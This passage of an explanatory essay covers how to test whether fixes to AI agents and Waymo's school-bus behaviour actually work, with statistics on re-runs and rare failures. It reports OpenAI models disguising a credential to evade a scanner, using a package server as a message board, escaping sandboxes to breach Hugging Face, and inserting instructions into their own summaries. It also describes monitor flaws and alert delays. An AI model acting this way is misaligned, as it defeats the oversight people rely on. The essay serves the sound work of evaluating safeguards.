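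The writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI on his blog, thezvi, for pausing the model and publishing the failures. His main criticism was that OpenAI had become better at catching attempts at misaligned actions without removing the model's motive for them. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely made such attempts. He accepts monitoring as one layer of protection but expects it to fail as models get better at avoiding it.

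Mowshowitz also doubted that better memory for instructions addressed the real problem, because he thought the model's goals were overriding its instructions. The disguised credential supports his view, since the model wrote that it was evading the scanner and so evidently remembered that the scanner had blocked it. Forgetting might still explain other failures in long episodes.

But the replay does not establish that the motive is as strong as before. OpenAI retrained the model, and the published examples show only that it still took some unwanted actions in the re-runs, if those used the retrained version. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much attempts fell, if at all.

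Two people at OpenAI commented publicly on the case. One, who posts as roon, thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this hindered its own work. The other, Dean Ball, called for careful measurement, monitoring and transparency. Neither was answering Mowshowitz, and OpenAI does not appear to have replied to him. OpenAI could answer much of his criticism by publishing the number of attempts before and after the training.

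### How many clean re-runs a repair needs

Suppose the unchanged model repeats a certain failure in 30% of re-runs. A developer trains it, re-runs the same environment five times and sees no failure. Even if the training did nothing, each run had a 70% chance of showing no failure, so the chance of five clean runs in a row would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of nine would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

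In general, if the reproduction rate is r, a useless fix produces n clean re-runs in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The lower the reproduction rate, the less a handful of clean runs can show:

| Reproduction rate | Chance of five clean re-runs with no fix | Clean re-runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03% | 2 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
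| 5% | 77% | 59 |

The same arithmetic applies to one re-run in each of several environments. If five failures each have a reproduction rate of 30%, all five re-runs will show no failure about 17% of the time, even without a fix. OpenAI's "small set" could therefore be ample evidence or almost none, depending on reproduction rates it didn't publish.

The developer also has to measure the reproduction rate, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. If the unchanged model fails in 3 of 10 re-runs, the best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 7%, the model would produce nine clean runs in a row about half the time even if the fix did nothing.

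Comparing the two sets of runs directly is safer. Suppose the old model fails in 3 of 10 runs and the new one in none of 9. If the training had made no difference, there would still be a 12% chance that all three failures came from the old model. With 20 runs of each model and six failures, all from the old model, that chance drops to about 1%.

An imperfect reconstruction can also lower the failure rate. If the rebuilt environment lacks a server involved in the original failure, the retrained model may behave well because it has no opportunity to misbehave. Running the unchanged model in the same environment would reveal this, because that model would also stop failing.

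### Why known failures make a fix look better

A set of past failures is a biased sample because it includes only environments where something once went wrong. Some of those failures were unlikely events that would probably not recur even without a fix.

A model with a 10% chance of misbehaving in each of 100 tasks will misbehave in about 10 of them in the first round. If the developer then installs a fix that does nothing and re-runs only those 10 tasks, about one will fail again, so failures will appear to have fallen by 90%. If the developer re-runs the other 90 tasks as well, about 9 of them will fail for the first time, and the total will again be about 10.

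Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a real possibility with agents, since most of the successful web episodes that Luan and colleagues repeated failed at least once. Including tasks where the old model behaved well is therefore the only way to tell whether failures have disappeared or just moved to other tasks.

Training on the same incidents used for testing adds another bias, because the model may learn to avoid those exact situations but still misbehave in slightly different ones. OpenAI didn't specify whether the replayed environments came from incidents it had also used to train the model or design the monitor. To avoid this overlap, a developer with 20 recorded failures could use 12 to design the fix and keep the other 8 for the final test.

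The set also contains only failures that someone noticed. Misbehaviour that was hard to spot is less likely to be in it, so a monitor may catch a larger share of these cases than of the misbehaviour in ordinary use. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not explain why its earlier system had caught the failures only afterwards, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

### A paired test

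A better test would run the old and the retrained model from the same starting points and score the same runs with both the old and new safeguards. During this part of the test, the safeguards would record alerts without pausing the runs, because a pause would prevent the tester from seeing what the model would have done next.

The starting points should include known failures that weren't used in the repair, as well as ordinary tasks of similar length. Reviewers who don't know which model produced a run would then label the misaligned actions and rate their severity on a scale fixed in advance.

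With invented results for 100 runs of each model, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Runs with a misaligned action | Of those, caught by the old safeguards | Of those, caught by the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 9 | 24 |
| Retrained | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The training reduced the number of runs with misaligned actions from 30 of 100 to 12. The old safeguards caught 30% of such runs for the old model and 25% for the retrained one, while the new safeguards caught 80% and 75%. Before the repair, 21 runs contained undetected misbehaviour. The new safeguards alone would reduce that number to 6, the training alone to 9, and both together to 3.

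These figures would show OpenAI which change accounted for most of the improvement. A single re-run of the complete new system would show only the final 3, and not whether the old system would have done just as badly in the rebuilt environments. The training also combined several possible influences, so isolating the effect of better memory would require another version of the model trained without the memory part.

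The safeguards then need a further round of testing in which they can pause sessions, because the outcome depends on what people do after an alert. The user may resume a session that should have stopped. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to a run that was using the package server as a message board, and let the run continue. An agent that resumes after a pause may also have learned what triggers the monitor. Old logs can't show how it would use that knowledge, for the reasons *AGENT-RISK* gives for retry gates.

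Re-running the failures of a model that works for days is difficult mainly because each run takes so long. A tester could save most of that time by restoring a snapshot taken shortly before each failure. But OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as episodes grew longer, and a re-run from a snapshot takes its early history from the old model. If the retrained model would have remembered its instructions from the start, the shortened test could miss the improvement. Some re-runs therefore need to start from the beginning.

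The developer must also keep the old model in working order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the main model involved, so the outside investigators could not make this kind of comparison.

### The weeks after access returned

By 20 July, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in that time. This is some evidence that the system worked under real conditions, which no replay fully reproduces. But OpenAI did not say how many sessions or hours this covered, so outside readers cannot calculate what failure rate the result rules out.

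The statement also depends on what OpenAI could observe. METR and Redwood Research reviewed its internal monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July and found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. No evidence has emerged that the long-running model exploited any of the flaws.

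As Mowshowitz noticed, the word "serious" does not rule out smaller circumventions. OpenAI had also kept tuning the safeguards to interrupt users less often. If it did this by raising the level of suspicion needed for an alert, the monitor in use on 20 July would catch less than the one in the replay. OpenAI said the tuning did not weaken the safeguards. Scoring the same recorded episodes with both versions would test that claim.

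OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after its post about the long-running model, and describes the main model behind the attack as an internal research model trained for persistence. This resemblance does not establish that they were the same model, so the attack is not proof that the repair failed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported the two cases as separate instances.

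The agents in the attack ran in research evaluations without the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products, and OpenAI's monitoring had until then focused on internal coding rather than research runs. The attack therefore didn't test the July safeguards, whether or not the two models are the same. If they are, OpenAI's statement about the weeks since redeployment could be true only of sessions under the new safeguards, because agents had broken out of their sandboxes elsewhere from 8 July.

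OpenAI published six more reports of misbehaviour on 16 September. The cases occurred during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI discovered one of them on 9 August, after the redeployment. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reported that an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work in that case. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* places that model in the Astra family, so there is no good reason to count the case against the repair of the long-running model.

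The lack of a reported failure is also weak evidence. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI described the six reports as an initial set, not a full account, and had acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public.

### Later replays and requirements

OpenAI later ran a cleaner test of a monitor by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI described the system in a post on 29 October.

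The activity came from the log, so the misbehaviour was certain to recur and the footnote about randomness in the July replay doesn't apply. As with a gate, the log is valid up to the first intervention, which here is the alert. But OpenAI built the expanded system after studying this attack, so the result shows that the system can catch a known incident, not how it would do on a new one. The result also provides no evidence about whether a newer model would attempt the same thing.

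A live case in September is better evidence on that point, because OpenAI could not have tuned the monitor to the incident beforehand. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The alert still came after the model had reached the internet.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the expanded system sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its initial screening for further review. This could help OpenAI estimate what the screening misses. If the sample contained three real problems, the best estimate would be about 60 in all the activity that had passed. Internal coding sessions skip the initial screening and go straight to a reviewing model, so OpenAI would need a separate sample to estimate what that model misses.

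The reviewing model checks coding sessions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. A long-running agent can do a lot in one turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A replay should measure both whether the monitor reacts and how quickly, because an alert raised after the agent deletes a file is too late to prevent the deletion.

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). At the time, the company was holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and validate the safeguards.

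On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI borrowed the practice from industries such as aviation. OpenAI's guidelines cover the investigation of misalignment incidents. An investigation can find the cause of a failure without testing the fix, so a safety case would need evidence that the cause was found and the fix was tested.

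By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage, and that a model needs a safety review to advance to the next one. Replays should also evaluate models and safeguards separately. For the long-running model, OpenAI would need to publish how often the old and retrained versions misbehaved in the same environments, but it does not appear to have released those counts.

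## A fix checked against outside records: Waymo and school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A driverless car is an agent that acts by moving instead of calling tools, and other people can film what it does. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars passing buses that had stopped for children. This is illegal while a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign. The cameras kept recording violations after Waymo changed its software. Outsiders could therefore check the fix against evidence that Waymo didn't control, which they could not do for OpenAI's long-running model.

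### The fault and the fix

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began an evaluation on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car had stopped at a school bus on 22 September, then driven around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents like it.

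Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes treated itself as an obstacle to the bus and drove on. Engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that prioritises staying stopped over getting out of the way, along with other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

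The December recall was a formal notice and added no new software. All 3,067 affected cars already had the fix, so a violation on 1 December happened after the fix but before Waymo filed the recall.

In the filing, Waymo wrote that it deployed the fix "following successful validation", but did not specify whether it tested the fix in simulation, on a closed course or on public roads, how many bus encounters the tests covered, or what counted as a pass. Its safety chief claimed the updated cars did better than human drivers, but KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025) contains no figures to support this.

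School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a four-hour test with two Waymo cars and seven buses. Waymo's statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* refers to joint "data collection" with the district on light patterns. Such data could help engineers improve how the cars recognise a bus's signals. But if a car fails in only a few of every thousand encounters, four hours with seven buses would probably not reveal the problem.

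Waymo could have run a more informative test on its own recordings by feeding the September encounters to both the old and the new software and checking that only the old software drove off. It may have done so. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for every relevant test and simulation, with answers due on 20 January 2026, but no answers appear to be public.

### Which software the cars were running

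The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had counted 19 violations when it wrote to Waymo on 20 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Later reports add seven more:

| Period | Software on Waymo's cars | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Older software at first, then the faulty release on most cars from mid-September | 14 |
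| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Some cars with the fix, some without | 5, the last on 14 November |
| After 17 November 2025 | Fix on all affected cars | 7: on 1, 11, 12 and 19 December, 12 and 14 January, and 25 March |

The three dates from 11 to 19 December come only from a news aggregator, Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, but they are consistent with the district's total of 24 violations by 12 January. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a total of 25 in early March, which is consistent with one more violation on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported the violation on 25 March.

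The five violations in the middle row don't establish that the fix failed, because any of those cars might still have been running the faulty release. Austin ISD pointed out in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that the violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had assured the district that software updates were in place. But the rollout had only begun that day, and the last of the five happened three days before it finished. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in every incident, which would show whether any of the five cars already had the fix.

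For up to 13 days during the rollout, Waymo's cars with and without the fix drove in the same traffic, so the company could also compare how often each group passed a stopped bus.

### What the bus cameras added

Austin's school buses have all carried stop-arm cameras since 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of the Waymo violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that staff found them by reviewing past video after the Atlanta case.

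A camera on the bus records the position of the stop arm and whether children are in the road. Waymo's cars have cameras too, but outsiders see that footage only if Waymo releases it. The district's video also let outsiders check Waymo's interpretation. The Texas Tribune reported that company officials at first rejected the district's assessment at a meeting in November. An assistant police chief for the district argued that Waymo must have known about the violations because it had paid every ticket on time. The payments are weak evidence of what Waymo's engineers knew, since the office that pays the fines may not have told them.

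Waymo's records covered events that the outside evidence missed. Its monitoring identified a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then drove on, but no citation followed. The company's logs can also show which software a car was running and why it moved, which can't be seen from the bus.

Camera coverage also differs between cities. Los Angeles's school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses. Without knowing how many of those buses have cameras, we can't tell whether the cars committed fewer violations there or nobody was recording them.

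### Why violations continued

The fix may have been incomplete, so that cars still sometimes drove on to avoid blocking a bus. The violation on 1 December could be an example. According to a district official in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. This rules out the possibility that the signals had only just come on, but the video can't show what the software was calculating, and finding that out would require the car's own log.

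The same violation can also have a different cause. The best-documented case occurred on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked remote assistance, where people advise cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

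This incident could have happened even if Waymo's software had passed a replay of the September failures. The car stopped as it should and sent a sensible query, but a person gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined the probable cause, which may include whatever allowed one wrong answer to send the car past visible stop arms. In its request, NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include equipment outside the vehicle and asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance. That scope is sensible because a child is in the same danger whether the car or a person makes the mistake.

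Some violations before the fix also appear to have had other causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it repaired, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, the fault would not explain seven of the district's 19 violations. Some of those seven must have come early, since FOX 7 Austin dates the first violation to the opening week of school, and the faulty release spread widely only in mid-September. Education Week also reported nine violations in Atlanta since May. Waymo may not have classified every citation when it filed its report, but repairing this fault perfectly would probably not have stopped all the violations.

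These explanations are hard to tell apart, as a rough calculation shows. If the seven unexplained violations had other causes, those causes produced about one violation every two weeks between 19 August and 17 November. At that rate, they would have produced four or five in the eight weeks to 14 January, or about three if schools were closed for three of those weeks. The cameras recorded six, which is compatible with the fix having removed either all or only part of the problem it targeted.

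Better detection is the least convincing explanation for Austin, because the district looked for violations in much the same way before and after the fix. The cameras were already in place, and the district searched the video back to August. Elsewhere, publicity may have led more people to look for and report violations. If so, a fair comparison would require applying the same rule to the older video and Waymo's older logs.

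### Violations per encounter

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars and replaces the earlier evaluation. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing. The post says the total is not public.

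This can't be based on the Austin violations alone, because 19 of the 26 known ones came before that date. If NHTSA counted those 19, it must have found at least 20 later ones. Austin's public record has only seven later violations, so at least 13 are missing from it. They may have happened in other cities or never led to a citation.

Even so, "most incidents came after the fix" does not establish that the fix failed. The number of violations also depends on how often the cars meet stopped buses, which can rise as a fleet grows. The denominator should be the number of encounters in which the law required the car to stop. With invented numbers, the same 28 violations can support opposite conclusions:

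| Invented scenario | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in both scenarios | 10 | 18 |
| Scenario A: encounters | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Scenario A: violations per 1,000 encounters | 5 | 1.5 |
| Scenario B: encounters | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Scenario B: violations per 1,000 encounters | 5 | 6 |

In both scenarios, 64% of the violations came after the fix. The rate fell by 70% in scenario A and rose slightly in scenario B.

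NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The only public indication comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Dividing Austin's violations by this national figure would give a meaningless rate, and Peña didn't specify whether an encounter includes passing a moving bus.

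The lack of a denominator also undermines Peña's claim that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. According to NewsNation, the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August. Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of that. Waymo's cars were less than a third as likely as the average driver to break the law if they accounted for 1% of all encounters with stopped buses, but nearly three times as likely if they accounted for 0.1%.

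Waymo said in November 2026 that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, especially after six violations in Austin between December and mid-January. But the period includes the summer holidays, and unrecorded violations don't lead to citations. The improvements may also include changes made after the November 2025 fix, in which case the months without citations don't show that the original fix was adequate. NHTSA had not reached a conclusion when it opened the query, and the NTSB's March 2026 account is only preliminary.

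### From bus stops to tool calls

Failure rates for software agents also need a denominator based on exposure. For an agent that deleted a production database, that denominator is the number of episodes in which it had the access to do so, because episodes in which it could only edit text add nothing to the risk. Reducing exposure is a different kind of repair from changing behaviour. Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News. Stopping during those hours would have prevented most encounters with school buses without making the cars any better at handling them. Replit's separation of development and production databases likewise protects live data even if the agent's behaviour hasn't improved.

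Waymo's case is easier to measure than most agent failures because school buses use similar signals everywhere and the cars meet them thousands of times a week. The deletion at Replit involved a code freeze, a shared database and possibly some empty query results, a combination that may never recur exactly. A developer has to group such episodes into a broader class, such as destructive commands against live data, and the failure rate will depend on how they define that class. The law also defines when a car must stop for a bus, while whether an agent was allowed to delete a file often depends on what its user meant.

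Many tool calls, such as deleting a file on a user's own computer, leave no outside record. OpenAI checked its deployment forecasts against production traffic, but it held both sets of records. For actions with serious effects, a company may have to arrange for another organisation to keep a record like the bus camera's before it releases a fix.

Agents that ask a person for approval can also fail in a way that closely resembles the violation on 12 January. A developer who checks only that the repaired agent pauses and asks would miss cases where the person gives the wrong answer, so the test has to continue until the agent either takes the action or drops it.

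A staged release is easier to use as a test with software agents than with cars. The developer can randomly assign users to the old or new version, so that both receive similar requests in the same weeks, and log the version in every episode. If the old version is too dangerous to leave running, the developer can't compare the two side by side and has to rely on earlier records.

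## How much re-testing a rare failure needs

Waymo's cars meet school buses so often that even a rare failure soon shows up on the road. A developer who re-tests a software agent before release may have only 20 runs without a failure, or perhaps 300, and that number limits what they can claim about the agent's failure rate.

### What clean runs can support

Suppose a repaired agent fails in a share p of its episodes, and each test run is an independent draw from the episodes it will meet in use. As in the earlier calculation with reproduction rates, n runs in a row are then clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

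(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n clean runs in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the rate at which n clean runs would happen 5% of the time. If the true rate were any higher, they would happen less often than that. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at that rate, with a million episodes a day |
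|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the clean runs alone can't show that. A single failure in 300,000 runs raises the limit to 1.6 per 100,000, and the developer would then need about 474,000 runs in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 per 100,000.

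Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the price of one complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 300,000 runs would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Even then, the result would not rule out a failure rate of ten in a million. At a million queries a day, even a rate of one in a million would mean one harmful output a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

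### Comparing the agent before and after a fix

It takes fewer runs to show that a fix has helped than to show that the remaining failure rate is tiny. If the old agent fails at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, the number of runs each version needs is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from two common choices, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. Such a test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none and detects a real improvement four times out of five. For a fall from 10% to 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0999 ÷ 0.0081, or about 97 runs of each version. Exact tests, which are safer when the counts are this small, need about 120.

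| Failure rate before and after the fix | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | about 100 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 1% to 0.1% | about 1,060 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | about 10,600 |

In three of these rows the fix makes failures ten times rarer, but the number of runs needed grows about tenfold from one of those rows to the next, because the test compares counts of failures. If the fix lowers the failure rate from 10% to 1%, 100 runs of each version should produce about ten failures from the old agent and one from the new. If it lowers the rate from 1% to 0.1%, getting the same counts takes about 1,000 runs of each version.

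The developer may also prove that the fix reduced the failure rate and still know little about the new rate. For example, one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.7%.

### AgentAssay's cheaper tests

Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, published AgentAssay in March 2026 to reduce the cost of such comparisons. It gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Inconclusive means the confidence interval is too wide to decide, which an ordinary pass/fail test would hide.

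Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 90% power. That figure fits a drop from 90% to 80% when the old rate is already known. If the developer also has to measure the old rate, each version needs about 210 runs.

AgentAssay reduces the number of runs needed in several ways. One is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks after every run how well two candidate rates fit the results and stops as soon as one fits clearly better. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%.

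The saving largely disappears when failures are rare. Suppose the test must distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million, with a 5% risk of error either way. Two early failures would be enough to accept the higher rate. But each clean run is very slight evidence for the lower rate, so accepting it would take about 327,000 clean runs.

AgentAssay can also turn each log into a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers that describes, for instance, which tools the agent used. A statistical test called Hotelling's T² then compares the fingerprints of the old and new agents. Bhardwaj reports that this test had 86% power to detect changes where comparing pass/fail results had 0%. But a developer testing a repair already expects the agent's behaviour to change, and the fingerprints don't establish that it has stopped taking the unsafe action.

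The largest advertised saving, 100%, comes from analysing existing logs, which needs no new runs. This is useful for checking what those episodes covered or whether the agent broke a rule, but it can't replace running a changed agent.

The evaluation covered five models and three scenarios in 7,605 runs, which cost $227 in total. Each run cost about three cents, far below the $5 to $15 that motivates the method, so it is unclear how well the savings carry over to long, expensive episodes.

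### Why repeats of one incident are not a sample of use

If a tester restores the *drafts* folder and reruns the agent 300 times, and the agent leaves the lease alone every time, the 1.0% upper limit on the failure rate applies only to that folder and that instruction, because only the model's sampling varied between runs.

Now suppose the tester uses 30 different folders and runs the agent ten times in each. If the folder alone determined whether the agent fails, the repeats would add no information. The 300 clean runs would count as 30, and the upper limit would be 9.5%. Real agents presumably fall between these extremes. For a total of 300 runs, one run in each of 300 randomly chosen folders gives the most information about the overall rate, while repeats are better for measuring how often one known failure reproduces.

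Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. They had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries. For one rewording of that request, they estimated it would do so 28% of the time.

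This example exaggerates the typical effect, since it uses the worst of 25 rewordings. The researchers' direct check used 10,000 answers per request, too few to confirm a rate of one in 8 million. But the rates for many other requests also shifted by a factor of ten or more. A tester who repeated only the original wording could have concluded that the model was safe on this subject.

Too few repeats can also mislead. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

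### Varying a known incident

A developer can use fewer runs by concentrating on situations like the one that caused the failure. In the lease case, the developer would test folders with shortcuts to other kinds of files, shortcuts inside subfolders, and differently worded instructions.

Suppose 2% of users' folders contain a shortcut. If 3,000 varied runs on such folders are all clean, the failure rate there is at most 0.1%, and shortcuts cause at most 2 failures per 100,000 episodes overall (0.02 × 0.001). Supporting the same limit with random episodes would take about 150,000 clean runs. This fiftyfold reduction holds only if the 2% is right and the invented folders resemble real ones. The 3,000 runs also do not test for failures in folders without shortcuts.

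The evidence that variations can predict new cases is encouraging but narrow. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could end up in both groups. Users' future requests will differ more from the tested ones than the other 70% did.

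Estimated failure rates can also depend on who or what writes the variations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used a second model to generate prompts and estimated how often the tested model's responses crossed a threshold, such as an excessive length. The estimates depended strongly on which model had written the prompts, and neither of the two prompt writers gave consistently higher estimates. A rate measured on invented cases therefore applies only to that way of inventing them until someone compares it with real use.

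### Searching for failures

Instead of sampling situations, a tester can search for ones that make the agent fail, which is a good way to find something to fix. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others because the tester looks in the wrong place.

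Importance sampling is a way to search and still obtain a rate. The tester alters a copy of the model so that it fails more often, counts the failures, and gives each one less weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) ÷ (number of runs)

weight of a failure = probability of that output under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered copy

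Suppose the altered copy deletes the lease in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each of those outputs is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 runs to produce one such failure.

The result depends on the altered copy failing in all the important ways the original does. If the original sometimes overwrites the lease and the copy only deletes it, the estimate will be too low, and the runs probably won't reveal the error.

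Angell and colleagues made their copies by adding a signal to the model's internal activity that pushed it towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The tests covered single answers from fairly small chat models, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

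Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the copy. They chose more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the rarest group of events, even counting the retraining. The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates from the smaller model fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average.

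The models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were properties of generated text, not harm done through tools. Long agent episodes will probably be harder because the weight of a failure is a product over all its tokens. Small mismatches between the copy and the original therefore accumulate, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

A tester can also break a rare failure into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that multiply the probabilities of reaching successive stages. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model and repeatedly shift their samples towards unfinished outputs that seem closer to failure. They judge closeness from the model's internal activity, so the gain depends on whether that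 activity shows early on that an output is heading towards failure.

These techniques need access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have. With snapshots, the customer could still estimate the failure rate in stages. If 1 in 100 episodes reaches a point where the agent is about to delete something through a shortcut, 10,000 episodes would produce about 100 such points. Continuing from each one 100 times would give about 10,000 continuations. If 10 of them ended in a deletion, the overall rate would be about 1 in 100 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. This method resembles the targeted re-runs in *AGENT-RISK*, and it misses any failure that doesn't pass through the chosen point.

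### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict how bad the worst case will be among far more queries than anyone has tested. They first measure the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour. They then fit a line to how that probability rises across the ten riskiest queries, and extend it.

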